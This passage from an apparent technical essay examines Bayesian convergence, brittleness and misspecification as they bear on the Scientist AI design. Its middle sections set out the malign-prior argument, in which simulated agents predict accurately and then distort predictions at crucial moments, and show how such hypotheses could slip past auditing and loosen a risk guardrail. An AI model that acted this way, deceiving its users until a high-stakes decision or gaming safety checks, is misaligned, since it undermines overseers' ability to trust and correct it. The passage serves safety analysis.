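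According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), such examples convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for large hypothesis spaces when reliable long-run behaviour was needed. Diaconis and Freedman themselves recommended using natural priors and working out the truths for which each one converges.

Much of the later work took a similar approach and proved rates of convergence for particular priors. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) uses two conditions, which also cover the case where the hypothesis space doesn't contain the truth and the target is instead the nearest hypothesis. First, the prior must give probability at least about e^(−nε²) to hypotheses within about ε² of the target in KL divergence. Second, the space must contain at most about e^(nε²) hypotheses that are distinguishable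 at distance ε. After n observations, the posterior then lies mostly within a small multiple of ε of the target. As a consequence, if we fit a curve to noisy data and assume normally distributed errors, the method can find the right curve even if the errors have a different distribution.

### Small changes, opposite conclusions

Each proven rate applies to a single prior. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013), by Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan, summarizes their results on what happens if the prior or the model is slightly wrong. The proofs are in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013).

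Their basic example estimates the mean of an unknown distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1 from a single observation, 0.5, recorded to some finite precision. Model A is a family of probability curves with one parameter, θ, which has a uniform prior. The curve concentrates near 0 when θ is near 0, and near 1 when θ is near 1. The posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. Model B is the same except that, in a narrow interval around 0.5, it divides the height of every curve with θ below 0.999 by a billion. If the interval is narrow enough, hardly any event has a noticeably different probability under the two models. But the observation fell in the interval, so Bayes' rule favours the few unchanged curves by more than a thousand to one, and the estimate of the mean jumps to nearly 1. A mirror-image model C would put it near 0.

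A second result applies when we specify only how the mean, the variance and any finite number of further moments are distributed under the prior. If the observations are precise enough, some priors that fit this specification will give a posterior mean near 0 and others near 1, regardless of how many observations there are.

More data can even make the posterior more sensitive to small differences between models. In another example, the prior estimate of a quantity is at most 0.5, and the probabilities that models in the space assign to each observation vary by at most 1% either way. The highest possible posterior value is 0.88 after 100 observations and almost exactly 1 after 1,000. Learning requires hypotheses to differ in how well they predict the data, and small differences multiply with each observation. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict.

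One could object that model B was rigged, because its gap sits exactly where the observation fell. Owhadi and colleagues answer that a search for the worst prior is always a search for one adapted to the data, so dismissing such priors would mean dismissing this kind of sensitivity analysis altogether. That defends the method but doesn't make model B any more likely, since someone who writes down a prior before seeing the data could put a gap in the right place only by accident. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that small errors in a model have small effects.

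How alarming this is depends on how we measure a change in the model. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, uses the change in the log-likelihood. Dividing a probability by a billion lowers its natural logarithm by about 21, so models A and B are far apart by this measure. Sprungk proves that the posterior moves by at most a constant times the change in the prior or in the log-likelihood, but the constant grows as the posterior narrows. For changes to a uniform prior on our coin, it is about 55 after 1,000 flips and 550 after 100,000. The extreme results also require very precise data. Bayesian inference is robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, and Owhadi and colleagues suggest that coarser models may be safer than very detailed ones.

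### A prior over every describable theory

A prior that gives positive probability to every theory with a finite description avoids much of this trouble. Finite descriptions can be numbered, so the argument from the 2024 paper applies. If the truth is among these theories, the data are independent draws and rival theories predict different data, then the posterior converges to the truth, and a Freedman-style decoy can't dominate it forever. Even if the truth involves a number with no finite description, such as a coin whose bias is an endless patternless decimal, finite approximations come close enough in KL divergence to meet Schwartz's first condition. A prior based on description length also gives less probability to theories with gaps like the one in model B, because a program has to specify the gap's location. For a gap one millionth wide, this takes about 20 bits.

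The Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not require independent draws. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies it to a weighted average of many theories that includes the true one. The average's predictions converge to those of the true theory, even for a claim about the whole future, such as that all ravens are black. But this covers only what the observations will eventually show, and they may never show whether a recorded claim was true or whether an unrecorded harm took place.

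The other limit is speed. With each observation, the evidence for the true theory over a rival grows on average by the KL divergence between them. For our 70% coin against a fair one, that is 0.12 bits per flip, so it takes about eight flips to make up for each extra bit in the true theory's description. A theory that is 1,000 bits longer than its rival would need some 8,400 flips, which are easy to collect. Suppose instead that the true theory gives a plant a one-in-a-million chance of exploding on any day, and under a simpler theory the chance is one in ten million. Each day's record then provides about two millionths of a bit, so it takes about 500,000 days of records to make up for each extra bit, or ten million days if the true theory is 20 bits longer. The prior's influence therefore lasts longest for rare disasters, unless other evidence, such as tests of the plant's parts, bears on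 the same question.

In his blog post, Bengio expected the set of plausible hypotheses to shrink exponentially with more data, provided the data were genuine and not consistently wrong. Schwartz's theorem supports that expectation, but the exponent can be as small as the one for the plant. Bengio and colleagues (2026) treat their accuracy claims as holding in the limit of infinite data and computing power, and propose safety margins and refusals to answer for the finite case. More computing power alone does not bring P_n closer to the truth.

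## The case that a prior can carry the goals of agents it models

A prior that covers every describable theory also covers theories about intelligent beings, some of whom might want to influence whoever uses the prior. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that such theories could take over the predictions of the Solomonoff prior, the best-known prior over all programs. Mark Xu developed the argument in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). *Malign* here means that the prior gives much weight to hypotheses containing agents who try to influence its user's predictions. A predictor with such a prior could match the posterior exactly and have no goals of its own, yet still give answers that serve those agents' goals.

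### Short programs with inhabitants

The Solomonoff prior assigns a weight to every computer program that prints a string of symbols. The weight halves with each extra bit of program length, and a string's probability is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict what follows 0101, we compare the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with that of the programs that print 01011. The prior that Bengio and colleagues suggest for the Scientist AI favours short programs in a similar way.

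The prior does not depend on running time, so a program that takes a trillion years has the same weight as one of the same length that takes a second. Xu imagines using this prior to predict what a certain person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe takes vastly more computation but perhaps fewer bits, because the universe's starting conditions may be easier to write down than the contents of a room. Most of the program would then consist of instructions for finding the person.

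Another program could simulate a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours, and print what they report. The shortest program for a task sometimes takes a detour that looks absurd. Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost anything in it is to call the command that runs ordinary Python and pass it an ordinary program. If the language had any safety features, the shortest programs would all bypass them.

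A universe with inhabitants might take very few bits to describe. Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule and can form very complex patterns. Programmers have written it in as little as 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. Xu starts with the 6-byte version, adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern on an eight-by-eight grid and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals, and estimates the total at perhaps 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The starting pattern is the least certain part of the estimate, because known patterns of about that size grow forever or, in a variant of the game, copy themselves, which is far from intelligent life.

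Life could evolve in the simulated universe without being written into the program. If it spreads, its descendants may discover that their physics is simple and conclude that a program containing them has weight in other people's priors. Some may want to use that weight. They could take control of the cells that a short program would be likely to read and use them to broadcast accurate predictions of our data. When a decision they cared about came up, they could instead broadcast a prediction that served their purposes.

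### How the detour could win

The inhabitants' program competes with the intended one, which simulates our universe and reads off our data. A large part of the intended program specifies where in the universe the data comes from, such as a particular camera, and a camera is no easier to locate than a patch of gas inside a star. The inhabitants have no reason to predict patches of gas, so they would consider only places where someone is using the prior to make an important decision.

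Suppose there are 2⁸⁰ possible places and 2⁵⁰ of them feed into such decisions. The intended program needs about 80 bits to name ours. Inhabitants who choose at random from the smaller group pick ours with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, which reduces their weight as much as 50 bits of program length would. Their program can therefore use 30 more bits to describe their own universe and still match the intended program's weight. Xu offers rough guesses at the real saving. Program lengths depend on the programming language, so the inhabitants would target users whose language describes their universe briefly, perhaps one universe in a million or in a billion. Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to target. Together these guesses imply a saving of 30 to 40 bits.

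Xu also estimates that describing a situation in which someone uses this prior for an important decision takes about a megabyte of information, and that the 16 bytes needed to specify a universe are trivial by comparison. But the intended program and its rival both have to account for that megabyte, so the comparison shows less than it seems to. The inhabitants gain only the bits that their guesses about the situation save over a plain address.

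Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), quotes a version by Wei Dai that does not need unusual physics. Take two universes with the same laws and different starting conditions. One contains a planet, Predictoria, whose people use the prior. In the other, a civilization called Adversaria has colonized everything and builds a trillion physical copies of Predictoria, with hidden machines that can interfere at crucial moments. The length of each program is then

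laws + starting conditions + address of the planet or of the copy

The copies add nothing to the description, because they arise when the program runs the laws forward. If the addresses are about equally long, each copy weighs about as much as the original, and together the copies outweigh it.

Specifying the address of one copy among a trillion takes 40 bits unless the copies lie in places that are easy to describe, and those 40 bits cancel an advantage of a trillion to one. Adversaria has the advantage only if copies of Predictoria take up a larger share of Adversaria's universe than planets like Predictoria take up of an ordinary one. A civilization that wanted influence badly enough could arrange that, though it would have to give up something to do so.

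The same conclusion can follow from a prior that is not defined over programs. Suppose someone facing an important decision thinks there is a 1% chance that a civilization somewhere runs a thousand simulations of each such decision in order to influence it. If she weighs each possibility by the number of people in exactly her position, the simulated ones outweigh the real one by 0.01 × 1,000 to 1, or ten to one. She should then be 91% sure that she is in a simulation, where what happens next depends on whoever runs it. If she does not multiply by the number of copies, her probability stays at about 1%. The argument therefore applies to any prior that weighs possibilities by the number of observers, whether or not it favours short programs.

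### Obstacles for the inhabitants

The inhabitants appear late in their universe's history, so a program that started reading at the beginning would print a great deal before they could control any of it. Xu reports Christiano's answer that the intended program has the same problem, because it has to start reading when the camera is switched on. Large numbers can also have short descriptions, as ten to the power of a hundred does. But the numbers still have to pick out a time in the right period, and Wyeth reports that another researcher, Abram Demski, worries that an address for a very late time in Adversaria may be too long.

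Inhabitants of different universes might also want different things, so their influences could cancel out. Xu replies that prior weight falls so steeply with program length that a single simple universe may dominate any given decision. If a hundred universes were equally influential, each could act with a probability of 1%, and all of them would gain on average if the stakes were high enough.

A more basic difficulty is that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, since that would require knowing which programs never finish. Beings inside a program therefore can't work out exactly what a user of the prior would conclude, though they may not need that precision to influence the user. People in a computable universe could use only approximations, and a practical approximation drops programs that run for too long, including any that simulate a universe in order to predict a camera's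 output. Dropping those programs would hurt the beings much more than a lack of precision.

A time limit would also hurt the intended program. As a commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out, it generally rules out our own universe as a hypothesis, because simulating the universe is so slow. That leaves fast programs that predict well, and the best of them might be a learned predictor with its own aims. The 2026 design is closer to the idealized case than to the practical one, since the prior that Bengio and colleagues suggest penalizes length but not running time. A real network can't run very slow programs, but its designers want it to come closer to P_n as computing power grows.

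Another commenter suggested that users could protect themselves by refusing to respond to simulators, who would then have no reason to interfere. The reply was that malign hypotheses are not marked as malign. To the user they are beliefs about what will happen next, and a person has to act on some beliefs. A guardrail that blocks actions above a certain risk is even less able to filter out their influence, because it receives only a number.

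### Good reasoning or a fault in the prior

Wyeth used to reject the argument for a different reason. If simulators are as likely as the prior implies, a careful person should expect interference too, so adjusting a prediction to allow for it would be sound reasoning, not an attack. On this view, a user disturbed by the prediction should either accept it or find an ordinary flaw in the evidence for it.

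Wyeth's mind changed partly because Solomonoff induction takes no account of where the predictor is. Under the prior, the data might come from the middle of a star or a random cloud of dust. But we know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, and is probably somewhere with intelligent life. The intended program needs bits to encode this fact. The Adversaria hypothesis needs almost none, because Adversaria simulates only places where someone makes decisions. Some of that hypothesis's weight therefore comes from explaining something that needs no explanation, and a careful person would not give it that extra weight.

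Wyeth's view has only partly changed. Adversaria needs simple physics, life that evolves early, enormous computing power and inhabitants who care a great deal about other universes. Wyeth thinks that even if it has all of these, it does not greatly outweigh the alternatives at the start, and its relative weight falls over time. Overall, Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

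The Scientist AI may be less exposed on the point that changed Wyeth's mind. A program in the Solomonoff prior prints a bare string and has to locate the source of the data by itself. A causal model in the 2026 design receives the name of a statement, such as one about rain in Montreal on a given date, and returns the equation for it. The name provides much of the information needed to locate the data. The system's own published forecasts are also variables in the model, so the prior already treats the predictor as part of the world. The causal model still needs bits to connect the word "Montreal" to a place, but Adversaria would save fewer bits than in the Solomonoff case.

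### A penalty that agents can avoid

The 2025 paper that proposed the Scientist AI gave a general reason to expect theories containing hidden schemers to have little posterior weight. Describing a schemer and its aims takes extra bits, and ten extra bits divide the prior probability by 1,024. The schemer also has to distort some predictions to get what it wants, and distorted predictions fit the data less well, which lowers the likelihood.

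A hypothesis that models an agent loses no likelihood because of the agent's goals until the agent acts on them. Suppose a bank clerk has handled thousands of small sums without stealing. One theory is that she is honest, and another is that she is honest until she is trusted with more than a million. Both theories give every record of these small sums the same probability, so the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their priors. If the extra condition adds ten bits to the second theory's description, and each bit halves the prior, the first theory is 1,024 times as probable as the second, whether there are ten records or ten million.

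That is still a useful protection, because a hypothesis with so little weight cannot lower the estimated risk by much. If the risk of an accident is 10% under every other hypothesis, a hypothesis with a weight of 1/1,024 under which the accident is impossible lowers the average only to 9.99%. To lower it to 1%, that hypothesis would need 90% of the posterior. Small weights matter more when the options are nearly tied, or when a slight chance of catastrophe is enough to stop an action.

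The penalty calculation assumes that someone adds an agent to a good theory. In Christiano's argument, the agents are a by-product of a program that was already short, and the comparison is between two complete programs. Xu uses this point to answer the objection that a predictor that turns malign after a million accurate predictions must be longer than one that stays accurate. The agents work out for themselves that they should predict well at first and interfere later, so the program needs no extra code for the change. Even the first penalty then applies only if the agents' universe and its address take more bits than the intended program, and nobody has calculated whether they do.

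Good past predictions do not rule out a malign hypothesis. A commenter on Wyeth's post pointed to a guarantee that a limited, computable version of Solomonoff induction shares with the original. If a 1,000-bit program in its hypothesis space predicts the data well, the method's total loss exceeds that program's by at most about 1,000 bits. Giving a probability of one in a thousand to something that then happens adds about 10 bits of loss, so the guarantee would allow around a hundred such errors. Another commenter replied that a predictor with goals could wait as long as it liked before making one. A malign hypothesis loses most of its weight once someone observes that it was wrong, but by then a single false assurance may have achieved its goal.

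Each crucial moment that passes without interference refutes the hypotheses that predicted interference then. Wyeth adds that only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so fewer candidates remain as time passes. This decline is slow, and Dai's version can avoid it. In that version, Adversaria ends each simulation after interfering and starts a new one from the untouched history, so the share of copies that have seen no interference so far need not fall.

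### Must the future obey the laws of the past?

Bengio and colleagues include a condition that bears directly on theories which fit the past and depart from it later. Requirement 3.32 says that for each future variable y there must be a past variable y′ with the same causal mechanism:

f_y = f_y′

A mechanism is the equation that a causal model gives for a statement. The requirement is that future predictions reuse mechanisms that past data have already constrained. Bengio and colleagues describe this as the assumption that causal laws, like the laws of physics, do not change with time.

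Suppose a coin has landed heads 70% of the time for years, and a theory predicts that from next Monday it will land heads 20% of the time. If every past event follows other mechanisms under the theory, it needs a new one for Monday's flip, so the requirement excludes it. This is a stronger protection than a ten-bit penalty, because it sets the theory's prior to zero rather than only lowering it.

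The clerk satisfies the requirement because the same mechanism governed all her past transactions. It takes the size of the sum as an input and returns "steal" above a million and "do not steal" below it, but nobody has seen what it returns for a large sum. Forbidding mechanisms with thresholds would be a mistake, because many true ones have them. For example, someone who had only seen water between 10 and 90 degrees would have to allow for the possibility that it behaves differently at 100.

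Another gap is that the formal wording requires only that some past variable share the mechanism, whereas the explanation after it refers to analogous past events. The past variables also include everything that could have caused the data under some causal model, observed or not, so Monday's flip could meet the requirement by sharing its mechanism with a bent coin that nobody recorded. A stricter version could require the match to come from observed events of the same kind, but someone would have to decide which events are of the same kind, and that decision would become part of the prior.

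The requirement is least effective against the agents in Christiano's argument. They follow a single policy from beginning to end, which is to predict accurately until something important comes up. The laws of their universe stay constant, and only the situation they respond to changes.

### Modelling a malicious agent without being one

Bengio and colleagues answer the worry about malicious agents in Appendix C.3 of their paper. They say that P_n may contain models of such agents without being one, since conditioning on data gives it no objective over the answers the system releases. If an explanation involving a malicious agent dominated the posterior, they argue, people could detect it by asking the Predictor how it explains the data. They add that such an explanation would make the system more cautious, because a posterior that models the agent correctly will give a high probability to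 the harm the agent does.

These answers work well for schemers inside the world that the system describes. Suppose a company has faked its safety tests, and the posterior gives this a probability of 40%. The design includes a learned component called the Explainer, which proposes statements that might explain the evidence, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. "The company faked its tests" is such a statement, so an auditor can find it. If the product is dangerous whenever the tests are fake, the estimated risk rises by the right amount and the guardrail may block the release, so the company gains nothing from being modelled accurately.

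Christiano's agents are different because they produce the prediction. The posterior averages the answers of all the hypotheses by weight, so if a program run by hostile inhabitants has 80% of the weight, their answer counts for 80% of the prediction. They will report a high probability of harm only when that suits them. P_n still has no objective and is still consequence-invariant, as it is under any prior, but the inhabitants would steer anyone who relied on it.

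Asking questions could fail to detect simulated beings for a similar reason. A causal model is a program, and running it could simulate beings that none of its variables represent. If an auditor asked whether simulated beings were choosing the predictions, the same program would contribute to the answer.

Bengio and colleagues treat the remaining danger as a malicious process in the network's weights that would make Q deviate from P_n. Their theorem about training addresses such deviations, so it covers a Predictor that gives a malicious-agent explanation more weight than P_n does, but not the weight that P_n itself assigns. The paper separately assumes that releasing P_n's own answers behind the guardrail would add no more than an acceptable amount of risk, as measured by P_n.

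Even a hypothesis that openly predicts disaster can make the guardrail less cautious. The guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it, and blocks the answer if the increase is too large. Suppose that releasing an answer raises the actual risk of a disaster from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a hundredfold increase, but the guardrail gives a weight of 1/1,024 to a hypothesis under which agents will cause the disaster whatever the system does. The estimated risk is then about 0.108% if the system releases the answer and 0.098% if it doesn't. The odds rise by a factor of only 1.1, so a guardrail that would have stopped a hundredfold increase lets the answer through. A limit on the total estimated risk would instead make the guardrail more cautious, since the estimate for releasing the answer is now about ten times higher than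 the actual risk, but any limit below 0.098% would block every answer.

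## The case that no hypothesis is exactly true

Data can remove the prior's influence, and the true theory can outweigh a malign one, only if the prior gives some weight to the truth or to hypotheses very close to it. Many statisticians think this condition almost never holds, and George Box's remark that "all models are wrong" has become a proverb among them. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, gives two practical reasons why models are wrong. Nobody has time to work out exactly what they believe about every possible outcome, so people use convenient formulas that only approximate their beliefs. And when a dataset has many variables, or comes from observation instead of a controlled experiment, it is hard to describe correctly how the data arose.

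*Misspecification* means that no hypothesis in the space matches the process that produced the data. More data weakens the influence of the prior but generally can't fix misspecification, because it doesn't add hypotheses to the space.

### The least bad hypothesis

Take two hypotheses, A and B, both false. Each observation multiplies the odds of A against B by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition:

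log posterior odds = log prior odds + the sum, over all observations, of log(A's probability ÷ B's probability)

By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent draws approaches its expected value. The expected value of one term in the sum is

KL(truth, B) − KL(truth, A)

A hypothesis's KL divergence from the truth is the expected log-probability of an observation under the truth minus its expected log-probability under the hypothesis. The first term is the same for every hypothesis, so it cancels when one divergence is subtracted from another. After n observations, the log odds between two hypotheses are therefore roughly n times the difference between their divergences, and the odds grow exponentially in favour of the one with the smaller divergence, whether or not it is true. If the list is finite and has no ties, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest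 divergence, which statisticians call the *KL projection* of the truth onto the space.

Robert Berk studied this case in 1966, and Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the result to infinite spaces in 2006, where it needs extra conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the prior puts positive weight near the projection but the posterior does not concentrate there.

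Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.6 and the hypothesis space contains only 0.3 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, which give divergences in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), we get

KL(0.6, 0.3) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) = 0.192

KL(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.105

Each flip therefore adds 0.087 nats on average to the log odds in favour of 0.8. With equal priors, as in the table, 100 flips with 60 heads give log odds of 8.74, or odds of about 6,200 to 1.

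| Flips | Heads | Odds of 0.8 against 0.3 | Predicted chance of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 6 | 2.4 to 1 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 60 | 6,200 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 600 | about 10³⁸ to 1 | 0.80 |

The prediction was closest to the truth before the first flip. A weight of 60% on 0.8 and 40% on 0.3 would predict the true probability of heads, 0.6, but the posterior can't stay at those weights because further flips keep pushing it toward 0.8. Other methods, such as stacking, choose the weights by how well the blend predicts. If tails stood for an accident, a guardrail using this posterior would end up reporting a risk of 0.2 when the real risk is 0.4, and the posterior would put more weight on the wrong figure as records accumulated.

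The odds of 6,200 to 1 also depend on getting exactly 60 heads. Each head replaced by a tail divides the odds by about nine, so 55 heads would give odds of 11 to 1 in favour of 0.3, the worse of the two hypotheses. The posterior favours 0.3 in about a quarter of all runs of 100 flips, but in only about one in 200 runs of 1,000 flips.

The problem is worse when the divergences are nearly equal. In *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models*, Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2025) consider a coin whose bias towards heads is too small to detect in the sample. The two hypotheses are that its probability of heads is 1/4 or 3/4. The KL projection is 3/4, but 1/4 fits nearly half of all samples better.

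### Too much confidence

A posterior's spread also indicates how far off its estimate might be, and misspecification can make that spread wrong even when the estimate is good. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012) proved a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for misspecified models. The posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred near the KL projection, but its width generally does not match how much the estimate would vary across repeated samples.

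Suppose a laboratory measures the length of a rod many times. Its model assumes that the errors have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, but the real standard deviation is 3. The average of n measurements still converges to the true length, but its standard deviation is 3/√n, while the posterior's is 1/√n. A 95% posterior interval will therefore contain the true length only 49% of the time, whether the laboratory takes ten measurements or a million. If the real standard deviation of the errors were 10 millimetres, the interval would contain the true length about 16% of the time. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, warn that the real coverage can be arbitrarily far below the stated level.

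The general formula for one unknown uses two quantities. V measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at the projection, and Λ measures how much its slope varies from one observation to the next. The two variances are

posterior variance = 1 ÷ (nV)

real variance of the estimate = Λ ÷ (nV²)

If the model is right, Λ equals V and the variances agree. For the rod, V is 1 and Λ is 9.

The safety margins in the Scientist AI design might not protect against this kind of error. Bengio and colleagues (2026) propose margins that cover the distance between the Predictor's answer and P_n. If P_n is itself overconfident, a Predictor that matches it exactly needs no margin by this measure, but its risk estimate is overconfident too.

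### One record in a million

The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of each outcome's probability under a hypothesis, and that logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. A rare outcome that is almost impossible under the hypothesis can therefore outweigh a million ordinary ones.

Suppose the hypotheses are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown centre. The data come from a bell curve centred on 0, except that one record in a million contains a typing error that puts it near 10 million. The KL projection is then centred on the overall mean, which is 10, although almost no data lie near 10. A sample of 1,000 records will usually contain no typing error, and its posterior will be close to 0. A single error would move the posterior to about 10,000. Park and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that the KL projection can be the wrong target.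 The traditional remedy is a model with heavier tails, which gives extreme values more probability, but Jewson notes that outliers sometimes still affect the posterior even under a standard heavy-tailed model.

Another of their examples resembles the estimation of rare accidents. Suppose the true chance of an accident is one in a million per day, and the hypothesis space contains only "never" and "every other day". "Never" gives probability zero to an event that can happen, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite, and the KL projection is "every other day". The posterior favours "never" until the first accident, then switches permanently to "every other day", which overstates the risk by a factor of 500,000.

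Another common measure, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. By this measure, "never" is off by one in a million and "every other day" by almost a half, so the projection is "never". Both measures give the truth as the projection when it is in the space, but otherwise the projection depends on the measure, and ordinary Bayesian updating leads to the one given by the KL divergence.

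### A posterior that never finds the best hypothesis

The KL projection may be poor, but it is the best hypothesis in the space by one sensible measure. Misspecification can also keep the posterior away from it. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford proved this for classifiers, programs that label each input 0 or 1, using a space with one good classifier and an infinite list of bad ones.

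In a simple numerical version of the example, the good classifier errs on 20% of inputs. Of all inputs, 40% are easy, and every bad classifier gets them right. On the other 60%, each bad classifier guesses independently of the others, so it errs on 30% of inputs overall. The prior falls slowly along the list, as it does if the negative base-2 logarithm of a classifier's prior probability is roughly the number of bits needed to write down its position.

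After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, the probability that a given bad classifier has labelled every hard one correctly by chance is 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. But the list is infinite, so some classifier near position 2⁶⁰⁰ will have done so. Its log prior is a few dozen bits below −600, and it fits the data perfectly. The good classifier has made about 200 mistakes, which give it a log likelihood of about −722 bits. The lucky classifier's log posterior is therefore higher by roughly 100 bits. It soon makes mistakes on new examples, but by then another lucky classifier from further down the list has taken its place. The resulting predictions stay wrong about 30% of the time, however much data arrives.

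The posterior does not concentrate on the good classifier, even though it has a positive prior probability and the smallest KL divergence in the space. By the argument for countable lists of theories, the posterior would have concentrated on a true hypothesis with a positive prior. The space is misspecified because each hypothesis pairs a classifier with a single error rate for all inputs, when some inputs are harder than others.

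Grünwald and Langford show that if the best classifier errs 1% of the time, Bayesian inference can end up erring about 4% of the time. They also prove that its long-run average error rate can't exceed about 8% in that case. A simpler method, which picks the classifier with the lowest guaranteed bound on its error, does find the best one.

This construction is artificial, so Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the same problem in ordinary linear regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. They simulated data with up to 50 candidate inputs. For about half the points, the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus random noise. For the other half, every input and the outcome were exactly zero. The models could use any number of inputs from the start of the list, but each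 assumed the same amount of noise at every point.

The best hypothesis in this space uses exactly four inputs and gets the relationship right. The zero points lie precisely on its line, so they look harmless. Grünwald and van Ommen averaged the results over 30 runs and compared them with runs in which the noise really was constant:

- **Constant noise.** Standard Bayesian inference did very well. It predicted accurately, found the right number of inputs and judged its own accuracy correctly. Raising the number of candidate inputs to 100 made almost no difference.
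- **Half the points at zero.** It did badly on all three counts. It eventually recovered, but it needed far more data to do so with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a strong sign, though not a proof, that with infinitely many inputs it would never recover.

This happens because a blend of false hypotheses can have a better log-likelihood than any one of them, as with the 0.3 and 0.8 coins. No single hypothesis can have little noise at zero and a lot elsewhere. But many complicated hypotheses together can imitate that pattern, because they agree when all the inputs are zero and disagree everywhere else. The blend therefore has the better log-likelihood, and the posterior keeps the complicated hypotheses, although each is far from the truth and their average predicts the outcome poorly.

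Grünwald and van Ommen call their test "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave this way. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) notes that with a finite list of models the posterior eventually favors the best one, but it can favor an arbitrarily bad one even when the sample is fairly large.

### Turning down the evidence

Jewson presents a way of looking at Bayes' rule that doesn't require any hypothesis to be true. Suppose we have to choose a distribution q over the hypotheses, and we want it to make the following total as small as possible:

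(the average under q of −log likelihood) + KL(q, prior)

The first term penalizes distributions that fit the data badly, and the second penalizes those that move far from the prior. The distribution with the lowest total is the ordinary posterior. Anyone who accepts this total as a fair measure of a set of beliefs can therefore use the posterior with a model they know to be wrong, and anyone who doesn't can change how the total is calculated.

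The simplest change is to raise the likelihood to a power w, called the *learning rate*:

generalised posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^w

With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with w = 0 the data have no effect. For the rod, w = 1/9 multiplies the posterior variance by nine and restores the intervals' stated coverage. With several unknowns, a single w generally can't correct the interval widths for all of them.

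Grünwald and van Ommen used a learning rate, w, to correct the posterior in their experiments. Their method, SafeBayes, tries values of w from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order, forms the generalised posterior from the points so far, and scores how well, on average, a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior predicts the next point. It then picks the w with the best total score. Scoring the blend instead, as a Bayesian naturally would, tends to pick a w close to 1, because the blend's score is what made the posterior go wrong.

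In a related test that fitted curves to 100 points, SafeBayes chose a w of about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiments with half the points at zero, it needed about twice as much data as when the noise was constant, which is reasonable because those points carry little information. It did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was right.

Learning rates don't help when the needed hypothesis is missing. For the coin with a true chance of 0.6, a learning rate of w = 1/2 reduces the odds after 100 flips from 6,200 to 1 to about 79 to 1, but the posterior still concentrates on 0.8 as the flips accumulate. Wu and Martin compared four ways of choosing w in simulated problems and measured how often the resulting intervals contained the KL projection. A method that tunes w until intervals from resampled data reach the stated coverage did best overall, but in some problems the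 misspecification was too severe for any of the four methods.

A larger change is to replace −log likelihood with another loss. For example, a loss that levels off for extreme values can keep one typing error from moving the estimate by thousands. The analyst must then choose the loss's scale, because doubling it makes the posterior more confident without changing which hypothesis has the lowest loss. Many of these losses lead to the true hypothesis if the space contains it, but to different hypotheses if it doesn't.

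Each choice of loss and learning rate still gives only one generalised posterior, and a training objective could in principle have any of these posteriors as its single minimum. The 2026 design uses the ordinary posterior, which makes good sense if the hypothesis space contains the truth.

### A space of all programs

Bengio and colleagues assume that it does. They call a causal model W *correct* if conditioning the prior on it gives the true probabilities, P\*:

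P_0(· | W) = P\*(·)

Requirement 3.11, the realizability condition, requires that at least one correct model exists. Remark 3.12 cites the Church–Turing thesis to support the claim that unrestricted language and code can express every known scientific model. The thesis is the widely accepted view that a computer program can carry out any calculation that follows step-by-step rules.

This is a good answer to the examples above. Short programs can describe a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, noise that affects only half the points, or a mixture of easy and hard inputs. If the prior gives such a program some probability and the data can distinguish it from the other hypotheses, the posterior should concentrate on it.

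Taken literally, the requirement can still fail harmlessly. In the paper's definition, each equation uses a finite number of random bits. With ten bits, an equation can make a coin land heads with probability 614/1,024, but no finite number of fair bits gives exactly 0.6. The error lowers the expected log-likelihood by about 0.0000003 nats per flip, so it would take millions of flips to matter.

There are two more serious gaps. First, the Church–Turing thesis is about calculations and doesn't establish that the world follows computable rules, and "every known scientific model" is a weaker claim than "the correct model". Second, P\* includes the process that determines which statements enter the dataset, and the causal models supply no equations for that process. As with the record-keeper who left out some of the heads, the prior has to get this process right, and allowing programs of any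 length doesn't guarantee that it will.

### A target too large to compute

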